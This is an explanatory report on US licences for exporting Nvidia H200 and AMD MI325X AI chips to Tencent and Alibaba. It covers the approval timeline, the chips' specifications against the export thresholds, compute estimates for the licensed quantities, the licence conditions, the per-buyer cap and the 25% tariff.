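# US export licences for Nvidia and AMD AI chips to Tencent and Alibaba

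## What did the United States allow, and when?

By 11 May 2026 the US Department of Commerce had licensed two American chip designers, Nvidia and AMD, to sell 150,000 AI chips to the Chinese technology company Tencent and 75,000 to another, Alibaba. The numbers became public on 19 November 2026, when the Foreign Affairs Committee of the US House of Representatives published the licensing records. The news of 19 and 20 November was therefore about decisions made at least six months earlier.

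The United States approved the sales between December 2025 and May 2026, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Eastland and Ford's Bloomberg report, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, also puts the approvals earlier in the year and gives totals as of May. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), which draws on the site's own review of the records, and Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) give the exact cut-off as 11 May. RedState is a partisan outlet, but its date is consistent with the Reuters and Bloomberg reports.

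Much of this had been public since the spring. On 14 May, Reuters reported that the US had cleared ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy Nvidia's H200 chip (Trivium China, *US approves Chinese firms to buy Nvidia H200s*, 2026). The same report mentioned a limit of 75,000 chips, apparently for each firm. An official count for each company followed in November.

The gap between the two dates matters because a good deal happened inside it. In June the Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies. Two days before the disclosure, Nvidia told investors that it no longer shipped H200s to China. Someone who dates the licences to November will conclude that Commerce approved Alibaba in the face of the Pentagon's listing, and that a large delivery is on its way. Both conclusions are wrong. (Tencent is a different case: the Pentagon had listed it in January 2025,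 well before the licences.)

### The companies, the licensing office and the chips

Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, and AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) is its nearest American competitor. The chips at issue are Nvidia's H200, which Eastland and Ford place two generations behind the company's newest line, and AMD's MI325X, also an older product. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games business. Alibaba built its business in online retail. Both companies also rent computing power to other firms through cloud services and build their own AI models.

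The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that grants or refuses export licences, made the licensing decisions under its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees BIS, received the licensing data directly from the administration. Its chairman, the Florida Republican Brian Mast, published the data under the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the committee release licence information when withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. The committee called this the most detailed public disclosure in the law's history in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026).

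An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic behind AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. It does thousands of similar multiplications at once, whereas a general-purpose processor handles a varied stream of instructions. AI chips are mainly used for training and inference. During training, they process huge amounts of data and adjust a model's internal numbers until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model to answer users.

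Training and running large AI models both require many chips. Training a large model on a single chip would take impractically long, so engineers spread the work over thousands of chips joined by fast connections. Once the model is in service, answering each user's question takes chip time, and a cloud company has to run its tenants' models as well as its own. Chinese demand for chips in early 2025 came partly from running models. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Tencent, Alibaba and TikTok's parent ByteDance were ordering more chips because customers wanted the low-cost models of the Chinese start-up DeepSeek.

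John Moolenaar, the Republican head of a House panel on China, cited reports that Tencent had used Nvidia chips to train its Hunyuan-Large model. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, the training probably needed more than 200 petaflops, or 200 quadrillion operations a second. A cluster of that size would meet the US government's definition of a supercomputer, and supercomputers have their own export restrictions.

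### What an export licence does

Most American exports need no licence, according to the International Trade Administration's *Export Controls*. *Issuance of licenses*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, limits each licence to the transaction that the applicant described and allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to approve an application in part or attach conditions. BIS can revoke any licence, wholly or partly, without notice, and a licence based on a false or misleading statement is void from the day of issue.

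A US licence permits a sale but doesn't require one. The seller may decide not to ship, the buyer may decide not to order, and the buyer's own government may keep the goods out regardless of the licence. A licensed quantity is therefore best read as a maximum. Approval, shipment and delivery are separate stages. BIS approves a sale when it grants the licence, the seller has shipped when the chips leave, and the buyer has taken delivery when they arrive in mainland China. On 15 May, within days of that month's approvals, TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that no chips were yet on the move and described a trade held up by both American security rules and Beijing's own security concerns.

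### From the 2022 controls to the H200

The restrictions behind these licences date from October 2022. Earlier controls mostly targeted named Chinese companies, such as Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The new rules restricted exports of a whole class of advanced chips to all of China. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rules mainly on military grounds, saying China was using such chips to produce advanced weapons and to speed up military planning and logistics. It also cited human rights abuses.

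For the next three years, Nvidia designed chips to fit under the limit as BIS tightened it. The 2022 rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so Nvidia offered the A800 and H800 instead, whose links to neighbouring chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second rather than 600. In October 2023 BIS changed its test to include total processing performance, a measure of raw speed, and performance density, which brought the replacements under the rule too. Nvidia then announced the H20, an H100 with fewer working cores but fast memory, which made it weak at training for its class but good at inference. AMD also had a chip for China, the MI308.

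In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for both chips. The government told Nvidia on 9 April, citing concern that the H20's fast connections would make it useful in a supercomputer. Nvidia first expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments, but recorded a loss of $4.5 billion in its results for the quarter (NVIDIA, 2025). AMD estimated its own exposure at about $800 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*.

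The administration reversed itself that summer. In July both companies said that Washington would let them resume sales, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade agreement with China over rare earth magnets. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. He said he had first asked for 20%, according to *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

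Lawyers and legislators objected to the government taking a 15% share of sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a statute forbids BIS to charge for export licences. The Congressional Research Service said both might be relevant. Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, told the Associated Press that the share was a tax whatever the government called it, and doubted that the arrangement would last.

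The licences did not by themselves restore the trade. After the US approved the H20, China's cyberspace regulator raised security concerns about it. By the time of the H200, Chinese buyers and officials had already shown that they might not accept chips that Washington offered.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, and that 25% would go to the United States. *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'* (Boak, 2025) reported that the permission excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and upcoming Rubin chips, and that Commerce was still working out the details for AMD and others. The policy had moved from allowing the H20, which Nvidia had weakened for China, to allowing an older-generation chip that Nvidia sold to its American customers.

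The government's share changed in form as well as size. ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* reports that a White House official described it as an import tax, payable when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan for a security review on their way to China. An import tax looks less like the export tax that the Constitution prohibits. The post itself did not grant any licences. BIS still had to change its rules, which it did in January 2026, and then decide on each application.

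### Timeline, December 2025 to December 2026

- 8 December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell H200s to approved customers in China.
- 13 January 2026: BIS issues a rule that opens H200 and MI325X applications to case-by-case review, as the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). It takes effect two days later.
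- 14 January: The White House announces a 25% tariff on chips in the same performance class, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
- 21 January: The House Foreign Affairs Committee votes 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for exports of certain AI chips, as reported in Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).
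- February: The Pentagon adds Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, then withdraws the new list, according to Eastland and Ford.
- 11 May: The period covered by the published records ends. BIS has by now approved the sales to Tencent and Alibaba; RedState found no shipments under the licences up to this date.
- 14 May: Reuters reports the approval of about ten Chinese buyers, Tencent and Alibaba included.
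- June: The Pentagon lists Alibaba again, and this time the listing stands.
- 14 July: Kessler tells the House committee that H200 exports to China have so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The same day Reuters reports further approved buyers, among them a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, as Shepardson and Freifeld noted.
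- 12 November: Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore chip buyer Megaspeed whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, according to Freedom Bunker. Nvidia reinstates him later in the month.
- 16 November: Commerce announces a rule to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips in data centres abroad.
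- 17 November: Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, tells investors that the company has stopped all H200 shipments to China.
- 19 November: The House Foreign Affairs Committee publishes the licensing records.
- 1 December: Huang answers questions from House committees under oath.
- 2 December: Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gives his own interview. By the committee's account, Nvidia had asked Alibaba and other Chinese firms to comment on the proposed conditions of sale, as reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).
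- By 5 December: Two House panels have released a 253-page record of Huang's interview and are pressing for an export-control law before the year ends, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026).

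## How powerful are the chips, and what could the licensed numbers do?

Of the two licensed chips, AMD's MI325X is faster on paper than Nvidia's H200. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. Numbers with fewer bits (binary digits) are less precise but faster to process. Nvidia lists the H200's memory as 141 gigabytes (GB), its maximum power draw as 700 watts, and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units, as 4.8 terabytes a second.

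AMD lists the MI325X at 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with 256 GB of memory, 6 terabytes a second of bandwidth and a power draw of 1,000 watts. It can do about a third more operations a second than the H200 but draws 43% more power. All of these speeds are theoretical peaks, and real programs reach only part of them.

### Why memory and links matter

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and multiply with them. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper on Huawei's AI servers. At 8 bits each, those 22 billion parameters take up 22 GB, which an MI325X needs about 3.7 milliseconds to read. The arithmetic,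 at roughly two operations per parameter, takes less than 0.02 milliseconds, so with a single user the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Cloud companies reduce the waste by answering many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters serves several people. But the chip also has to hold a working record of each user's conversation, which takes memory. At 8 bits, Qwen3-235B fits on one MI325X with about 20 GB left over, but it needs at least two H200s. The H200 does arithmetic no faster than its predecessor, the H100, but it has 76% more memory and 43% more bandwidth, and SemiAnalysis reports that it generates text materially faster.

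Reading a user's question depends less on memory speed, because the chip can process all the words together and does more arithmetic for each byte it fetches. Training is also limited mainly by arithmetic, but it depends on the connections between chips too. Engineers may split each large multiplication among several chips, which must exchange partial results before the next step can start. They may also give groups of chips different portions of the training text, and the groups must then combine their corrections to the model. In both cases, slow links leave the chips idle. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* explains that chips exchange partial results so frequently that engineers often confine this traffic to one server.

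Inside a server of eight H200s, each chip can transfer 450 GB a second in each direction at once. Nvidia advertises the sum, 900 GB a second. AMD's MI325X has almost the same total, but divides it among seven links, one to each of the other chips in its server. Data moves between servers over a slower network. Nvidia's newer systems connect 72 chips on the fast network, so less data has to use the slower one. On the slower network, each chip's data rate is a ninth as high, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing.

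The January 2026 rule does not cap link speed, although applicants must report it. In 2022, by contrast, Nvidia had to slow its links to 400 GB a second to sell in China. The H200's links run at 900 GB a second, measured the same way.

### How close the chips come to the limits

The rule does limit arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. For arithmetic it uses total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows:

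TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can do each second. Makers count each one as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the formula doubles MacTOPS to get the speed on the data sheet. Multiplying by bit length then puts fast work on short numbers and slower work on long ones on the same scale. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. At a TPP of 4,800, a data-centre chip needs a licence for export anywhere in the world, unless an exception applies.

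Only "dense" speeds count. Some chips can skip part of the work when engineers have set a regular share of a model's numbers to zero, and makers then quote a "sparse" speed twice as high. NVIDIA's table for the H200 prints the sparse figures. Anyone who puts its 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations into the formula will get 31,664 and conclude that the H200 is too fast to qualify. The dense figures give:

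- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- MI325X: 2,614.9 × 8 = 20,919

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The H200 is at about three-quarters of both ceilings. The MI325X is at 92% of the bandwidth ceiling and 99.6% of the TPP ceiling. Raising its clock speed from 2,100 megahertz by less than 10 megahertz would push its TPP over the ceiling. The bureau cited both chips as examples of chips that qualify for this review, so it very probably chose 21,000 with the MI325X in mind.

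### Newer American chips and Huawei's best

Nvidia has released two generations of chips since the H200, Blackwell and Rubin. Epoch AI lists the B300, the fastest Blackwell chip, at 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. The Rubin figures come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. Huawei is the leading Chinese chip designer, and the figures for its Ascend 950 come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

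Xu (2025), one of Huawei's chairmen, said in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that a system of 384 of the company's older Ascend 910C chips performs 300,000 trillion operations a second. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* identifies that as a dense 16-bit figure, which works out at 781 trillion per chip. Nvidia built the H20 to stay under the US thresholds for data-centre chips, which begin at a TPP of 1,600 for chips with high performance per square millimetre of silicon and at 2,400 for less dense ones such as the H20.

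| Chip | Dense speed, trillion operations a second | TPP | TPP relative to H200 | Memory bandwidth, TB a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | – | under 2,400 | under 0.16 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 at 8 bits | 8,000 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 781 at 16 bits | 12,500 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 1 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 at 8 bits | 20,919 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
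| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 13,500 at 4 bits | 54,000 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 at 8 bits | 140,000 | 8.8 | 22.0 |

The H200 has more than six times the H20's TPP but only a fifth more memory bandwidth, so moving from the H20 to the H200 helps training far more than it helps running models. Blackwell and Rubin exceed both ceilings by a wide margin. Rubin is nearly nine times as fast as the H200 in 8-bit arithmetic but about four times as fast in 16-bit, because Nvidia has put most of the improvement into lower-precision arithmetic.

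Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has a lower TPP than the 910C it replaces. Epoch AI suggests this is because Huawei used smaller pieces of silicon, probably to avoid the many defects its Chinese supplier produces in large ones. But the 950 handles 8-bit and 4-bit formats that the 910C lacks, and its links are 2.5 times as fast. Which Huawei chip is better depends on the job, but the H200 beats both on arithmetic and memory bandwidth.

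The 950 is also only partly on the market. Huawei scheduled the 950DT, its version for training and text generation, for the last quarter of 2026. Huawei Cloud planned to start renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects many Chinese developers to begin training on the 950DT in 2027 and admits it cannot make enough chips for the home market. An earlier product, the Atlas 350 card, reaches 1.56 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, below the 2 quadrillion Huawei had announced for its chip, and draws 600 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. The H200 therefore has about twice the Atlas 350's TPP per watt.

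Comparing single chips somewhat understates what Huawei can offer, because it makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei's 384-chip system does almost twice the arithmetic of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack. Software, however, is a disadvantage for Huawei. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but the run failed and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

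### Alibaba's 75,000 H200s

Suppose Alibaba received every H200 on its licence and used them all to train one model for 90 days. It would need 9,375 servers with eight H200s each, the usual arrangement, as in the server Lenovo Press describes.

The chips alone would draw 52.5 megawatts (75,000 × 700 watts). Allowing 4.4 kilowatts for each server's general-purpose processors, network cards and fans brings the server's total to 10 kilowatts. Adding 20% for cooling and electrical losses gives 112.5 megawatts for the whole site. Both the 4.4 kilowatts and the 20% are assumptions. If the other parts of the server drew half as much, the site total would be 88 megawatts; if instead cooling and losses added 50%, it would be 141 megawatts.

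For the computation, assume 16-bit arithmetic and a utilisation of 40%, meaning that the chips do useful training work at 40% of their peak speed on average. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

75,000 chips × 989.5 trillion operations a second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 operations

The result is proportional to each of these factors. At 30% utilisation it falls to 1.7 × 10^26, and at 50% it rises to 2.9 × 10^26. If Alibaba kept half the chips for its cloud customers, the result would halve. Training at 8 bits could double the original result to 4.6 × 10^26, though the gain would be smaller if, as is usual, engineers kept some steps at higher precision.

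### Tencent's 150,000 chips

Tencent's licensed total is 75,000 H200s and 75,000 MI325Xs. The same assumptions apply, except that a server with eight MI325Xs needs 12.4 kilowatts because each chip draws 300 watts more than an H200.

| | Servers | Chips alone, MW | Whole site, MW | Operations in 90 days, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba: 75,000 H200s | 9,375 | 52.5 | 112.5 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Tencent: 75,000 H200s | 9,375 | 52.5 | 112.5 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
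| Tencent: 75,000 MI325Xs | 9,375 | 75 | 139.5 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Tencent: both | 18,750 | 127.5 | 252 | 5.4 × 10^26 |

Tencent would struggle to use all 5.4 × 10^26 operations to train one model, because Nvidia's and AMD's chips use different links and different software (CUDA and ROCm). It would be easier to do two separate training runs, or to train on one make of chip and serve users on the other. The AMD figure is also less certain than the Nvidia one, because it assumes that Tencent's engineers could get 40% of peak performance from both makes. If they got only 30% from AMD's chips, the MI325Xs would do no more training than the H200s.

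### How large is that?

Either company's licensed chips would be more than enough to train the kind of model Chinese companies were releasing in 2025. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token of text. For Qwen3-235B, with 22 billion active parameters and an assumed 36 trillion tokens, that comes to about 4.8 × 10^24 operations. Alibaba's licensed chips could do nearly fifty such runs in 90 days. The estimate leaves out experiments and failed attempts, which also use a lot of a developer's computing power.

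Comparing the licensed chips with the largest American efforts is harder, because the leading developers seldom publish how much computation their models took. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips, so 75,000 H200s would be enough by number alone. However, newer chips do much more with the same electricity. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips that reaches 160 quintillion 16-bit operations a second (a quintillion is a million trillion). Alibaba's H200s would reach 74 quintillion and need slightly more power. The gap is wider at 8 bits, where the Rubin site reaches 700 quintillion operations a second and Alibaba's H200s would reach 148 quintillion.

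Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, the Rubin site would do 5.0 × 10^26 operations at 16 bits. That is almost as many as all of Tencent's chips would do, and it would use well under half the electricity. American developers are building one-gigawatt sites, ten times as large as the Rubin site. A site that size filled with Rubin chips could do about twenty times as much 16-bit training as Alibaba's whole allotment.

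The older chips compare better when used for running models. Alibaba's H200s would have 45% of the Rubin site's total memory bandwidth and nearly 90% of its memory. Tencent's 150,000 chips would match the site's bandwidth and have more than twice its memory, though they would again use much more power.

Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents according to their TPP, and an H200 counts as one because it has the same TPP as an H100. Alibaba's licence covers 75,000 H100-equivalents and Tencent's about 174,000, for a total of about 249,000. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so the chips licensed to the two companies equal about four days of its output.

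Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026. The chips covered by the two licences have 28% as much arithmetic capacity as that output and about 30% as much memory bandwidth. In practice the share is probably higher, because Huawei's less mature software keeps its chips further from their rated speeds. The US approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese buyers in all. If all of them were H200s, they would have slightly more arithmetic capacity than Huawei's expected 2026 output.

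## How does a company get a licence to sell these chips to China?

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to export Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X to China under a presumption of denial, which some lawyers regarded as an effective ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). On 15 January, BIS dropped the presumption for chips under its two performance ceilings and began to judge each application on its merits.

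The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the seller must file a certification about American supply, the buyer and testing, or promise to file it before export. Otherwise, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) goes back to presuming denial. BIS can still refuse a licence when the certification is complete. It expected the rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

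### What the seller has to certify

The seller first reports the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed, memory capacity and power draw, and the number of units it has shipped to American customers. It must also explain any change in the specifications since launch, which makes it harder to sell an improved chip under an old name.

To protect American supply, the seller must certify that it will not fill a Chinese order if that would delay any American order, existing or new, for any of its advanced chips. It must also certify that production for China will not take factory capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for American users. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, says that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips, makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips with the same processes, and that its capacity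 is severely constrained. The condition is therefore hard to meet with newly made H200s under a strict reading. Chips already in stock are easier to justify, and the rule allows for "normal lead times" on American orders. Congress had considered a similar requirement in a failed bill that Nvidia opposed, according to The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer*.

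The seller must also confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the sale may be on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of parties to which exports require a special licence. Parties barred from buying the chips may not use them over a network either.

The rules on remote use matter for Tencent and Alibaba because both rent out computing power. The seller has to obtain a description of how the buyer screens its customers. It also gives BIS a list of the intended cloud users who are based in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or who have parent companies there. For a large Chinese cloud company, the list could include most of its customers.

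Another condition bars a buyer that rents out computing power from transferring the weights (the internal numbers) of a model trained on the chips to any user not listed in the application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. Taken literally, the condition would stop it from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s.

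The certification also describes the physical security of the buyer's site. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of sellers' certifications, but much of the information comes from the buyer. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and said afterwards that Teter knew of no checks by Nvidia on H200s after they had reached China (The New Republic, *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*).

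Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters report that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist. If the chips came from a licensed sale, the screening failed, but smuggled chips would never have been subject to the certification.

### Testing in the United States

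Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the licence application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may not own a stake in the buyer, the seller or any other party, or gain anything from the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and its clients then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

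The laboratory can test a representative sample from each batch rather than every chip, and the rule sets no minimum sample size. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement that testing would verify both performance and security, but the rule's detailed requirements cover only performance (TPP, memory and link speed). A laboratory could therefore approve a shipment without examining how anyone might misuse or divert the chips.

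### The 50% cap

For each chip model, the computing power that a seller exports to China and Macau may be at most half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The rule measures this in TPP, but every chip of one model has the same TPP, so the calculation reduces to a count:

chips exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × chips shipped to US customers by the application date

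The committee's records show 879,868 approved chips. The Washington Post reported that about 580,000 of them were Nvidia's, which would leave about 300,000 for AMD. Mathur, in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, gives figures for part of the total:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
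| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 |
| Total listed | 249,780 | 225,000 |

These approvals confirm Tencent's even split between the two makers. They cover 54% of all the approved chips and are consistent with the overall split the Post reported, but they cannot confirm it.

To export all 580,000 approved H200s, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 1.16 million to American customers. If it had shipped only 900,000, it could export 450,000 and would have to hold back the other 130,000 despite their licences. AMD would need to have shipped about 600,000 MI325Xs to American customers to send 300,000 to China. Nvidia's shipments and AMD's own sales of other models would not count towards that figure. Since AMD's AI chip business is much smaller than Nvidia's, the cap is probably a tighter limit for AMD.

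The binding text of the rule counts American shipments only up to the time of the application, although BIS's introduction compares total shipments. Later American sales can support a new application but don't raise the ceiling on the old one. A chip that nobody has bought in the United States has a ceiling of zero, so a company cannot use this route for a model designed only for China, as Nvidia's H20 was.

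### What stayed closed

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A company that wants to send H200s to China directly from Taiwan, or from a warehouse in Singapore, still faces a presumption of denial. So does anyone who wants to transfer controlled chips between users in China.

BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned sites outside China. Alibaba could get H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou but would probably be refused them for one in Malaysia. The law firm Pillsbury says a company's corporate structure alone can rule out case-by-case review.

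This restriction excluded much of what the buyers wanted. According to The Business Times, most requests for H200 licences were for use outside China, including an application from Alibaba for Malaysian data centres. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told legislators in January that the rules would not let Chinese companies use the H200 to build data centres abroad and compete with American cloud companies. Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries until BIS restricted such rentals in November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

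### Who decides

The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State take part in licensing decisions. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reports that BIS described the process this way in 2021, when a congressional committee released an earlier set of licensing records.

Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets out how the departments that review licence applications settle disagreements. BIS refers an application to the other departments, which have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, an interagency Operating Committee discusses the case and its chair, a Commerce appointee, decides. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority vote, then to a board of cabinet members, and finally to the President.

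The President announced the H200 policy before the departments reviewed any applications under it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it "the president's deal", The Business Times reported. Officials could still influence the conditions, and much of the argument was about those. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays Semafor's account of a January call with more than a dozen officials. In that account, Teter said he was in a meeting with Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and that the President wanted the matter to go fast.

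The officials' proposal would have required sellers to identify the buyers' cloud customers before any shipment, and to screen every customer whose order exceeded a few thousand chips. Teter called the cloud-customer requirement a deal-killer. Nvidia also tried to raise the screening threshold to tens of thousands of chips.

The Chinese buyers also commented on the proposed conditions. According to the House committee's summary of Teter's testimony, Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Teter the conditions, and Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for their views. The companies suggested edits, and at Kessler's request Teter presented their position to the US agencies on a call. Khaleej Times reports that it is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the changes. The department replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants, and that the result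 was a "lengthy and robust" set of conditions. Consulting an applicant is ordinary, since a seller knows which conditions it can carry out, but it matters whether the Chinese buyers' edits were adopted because the conditions were meant to restrain them.

### The cap of 75,000 chips per buyer

The January rule contains no limit per buyer. The idea of one became public in March 2026, when Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by The Business Times, that officials were considering a maximum of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company. They had already set an overall limit of about one million chips for China, far below what Nvidia first proposed. Some officials thought the limit on volume was the most important restriction, because a million H200s in one cluster would make one of the world's largest supercomputers.

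By May the number had become part of the licence terms. CNA's *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* reports that two people familiar with the matter told Reuters each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 chips, from Nvidia or through approved distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) later put the allowance at up to 100,000 per company. The committee's records support the lower number, which appears in them repeatedly.

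In March officials planned to count Nvidia's and AMD's chips together under the cap, which would have limited Tencent to 75,000 in all. Tencent and ByteDance instead received approval for 75,000 from each maker. The cap seems to have applied separately to each buyer's purchases from each maker, so a company buying from both could get twice as many chips. The published accounts don't explain why officials dropped the combined count.

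The limit affected Alibaba most clearly. It sought roughly 950,000 chips and was approved for 75,000, or about 8%, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The ban on overseas sites may explain part of the difference, since Alibaba wanted some of the chips for Malaysia.

### How the government collects its 25%

The 25% payment does not appear in the BIS rule, although Business Today lists it among the rule's conditions. Trump imposed it in a proclamation of 14 January as a tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The tariff took effect on 15 January, the same day as the BIS rule.

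TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but BIS will consider only exports from the United States, so the seller has to bring them there for testing. When the chips enter the country, the importer owes customs 25% of their value. After testing, the seller can send them on to China.

The duty applies to chips in two narrow performance bands, and to products that contain such chips, so putting them in a server first does not avoid it. The limits come from White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*:

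| TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB a second | Licensed chip in this band |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | H200 (15,832 and 4,800) |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | MI325X (20,919 and 6,000) |

The White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) exempts from the duty imports for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer and industrial products, and public bodies. The commerce secretary can add other uses. Companies that import goods and then re-export them can normally reclaim most of the duty, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation rules out drawback, so a seller cannot reclaim the duty this way when the chips leave for China.

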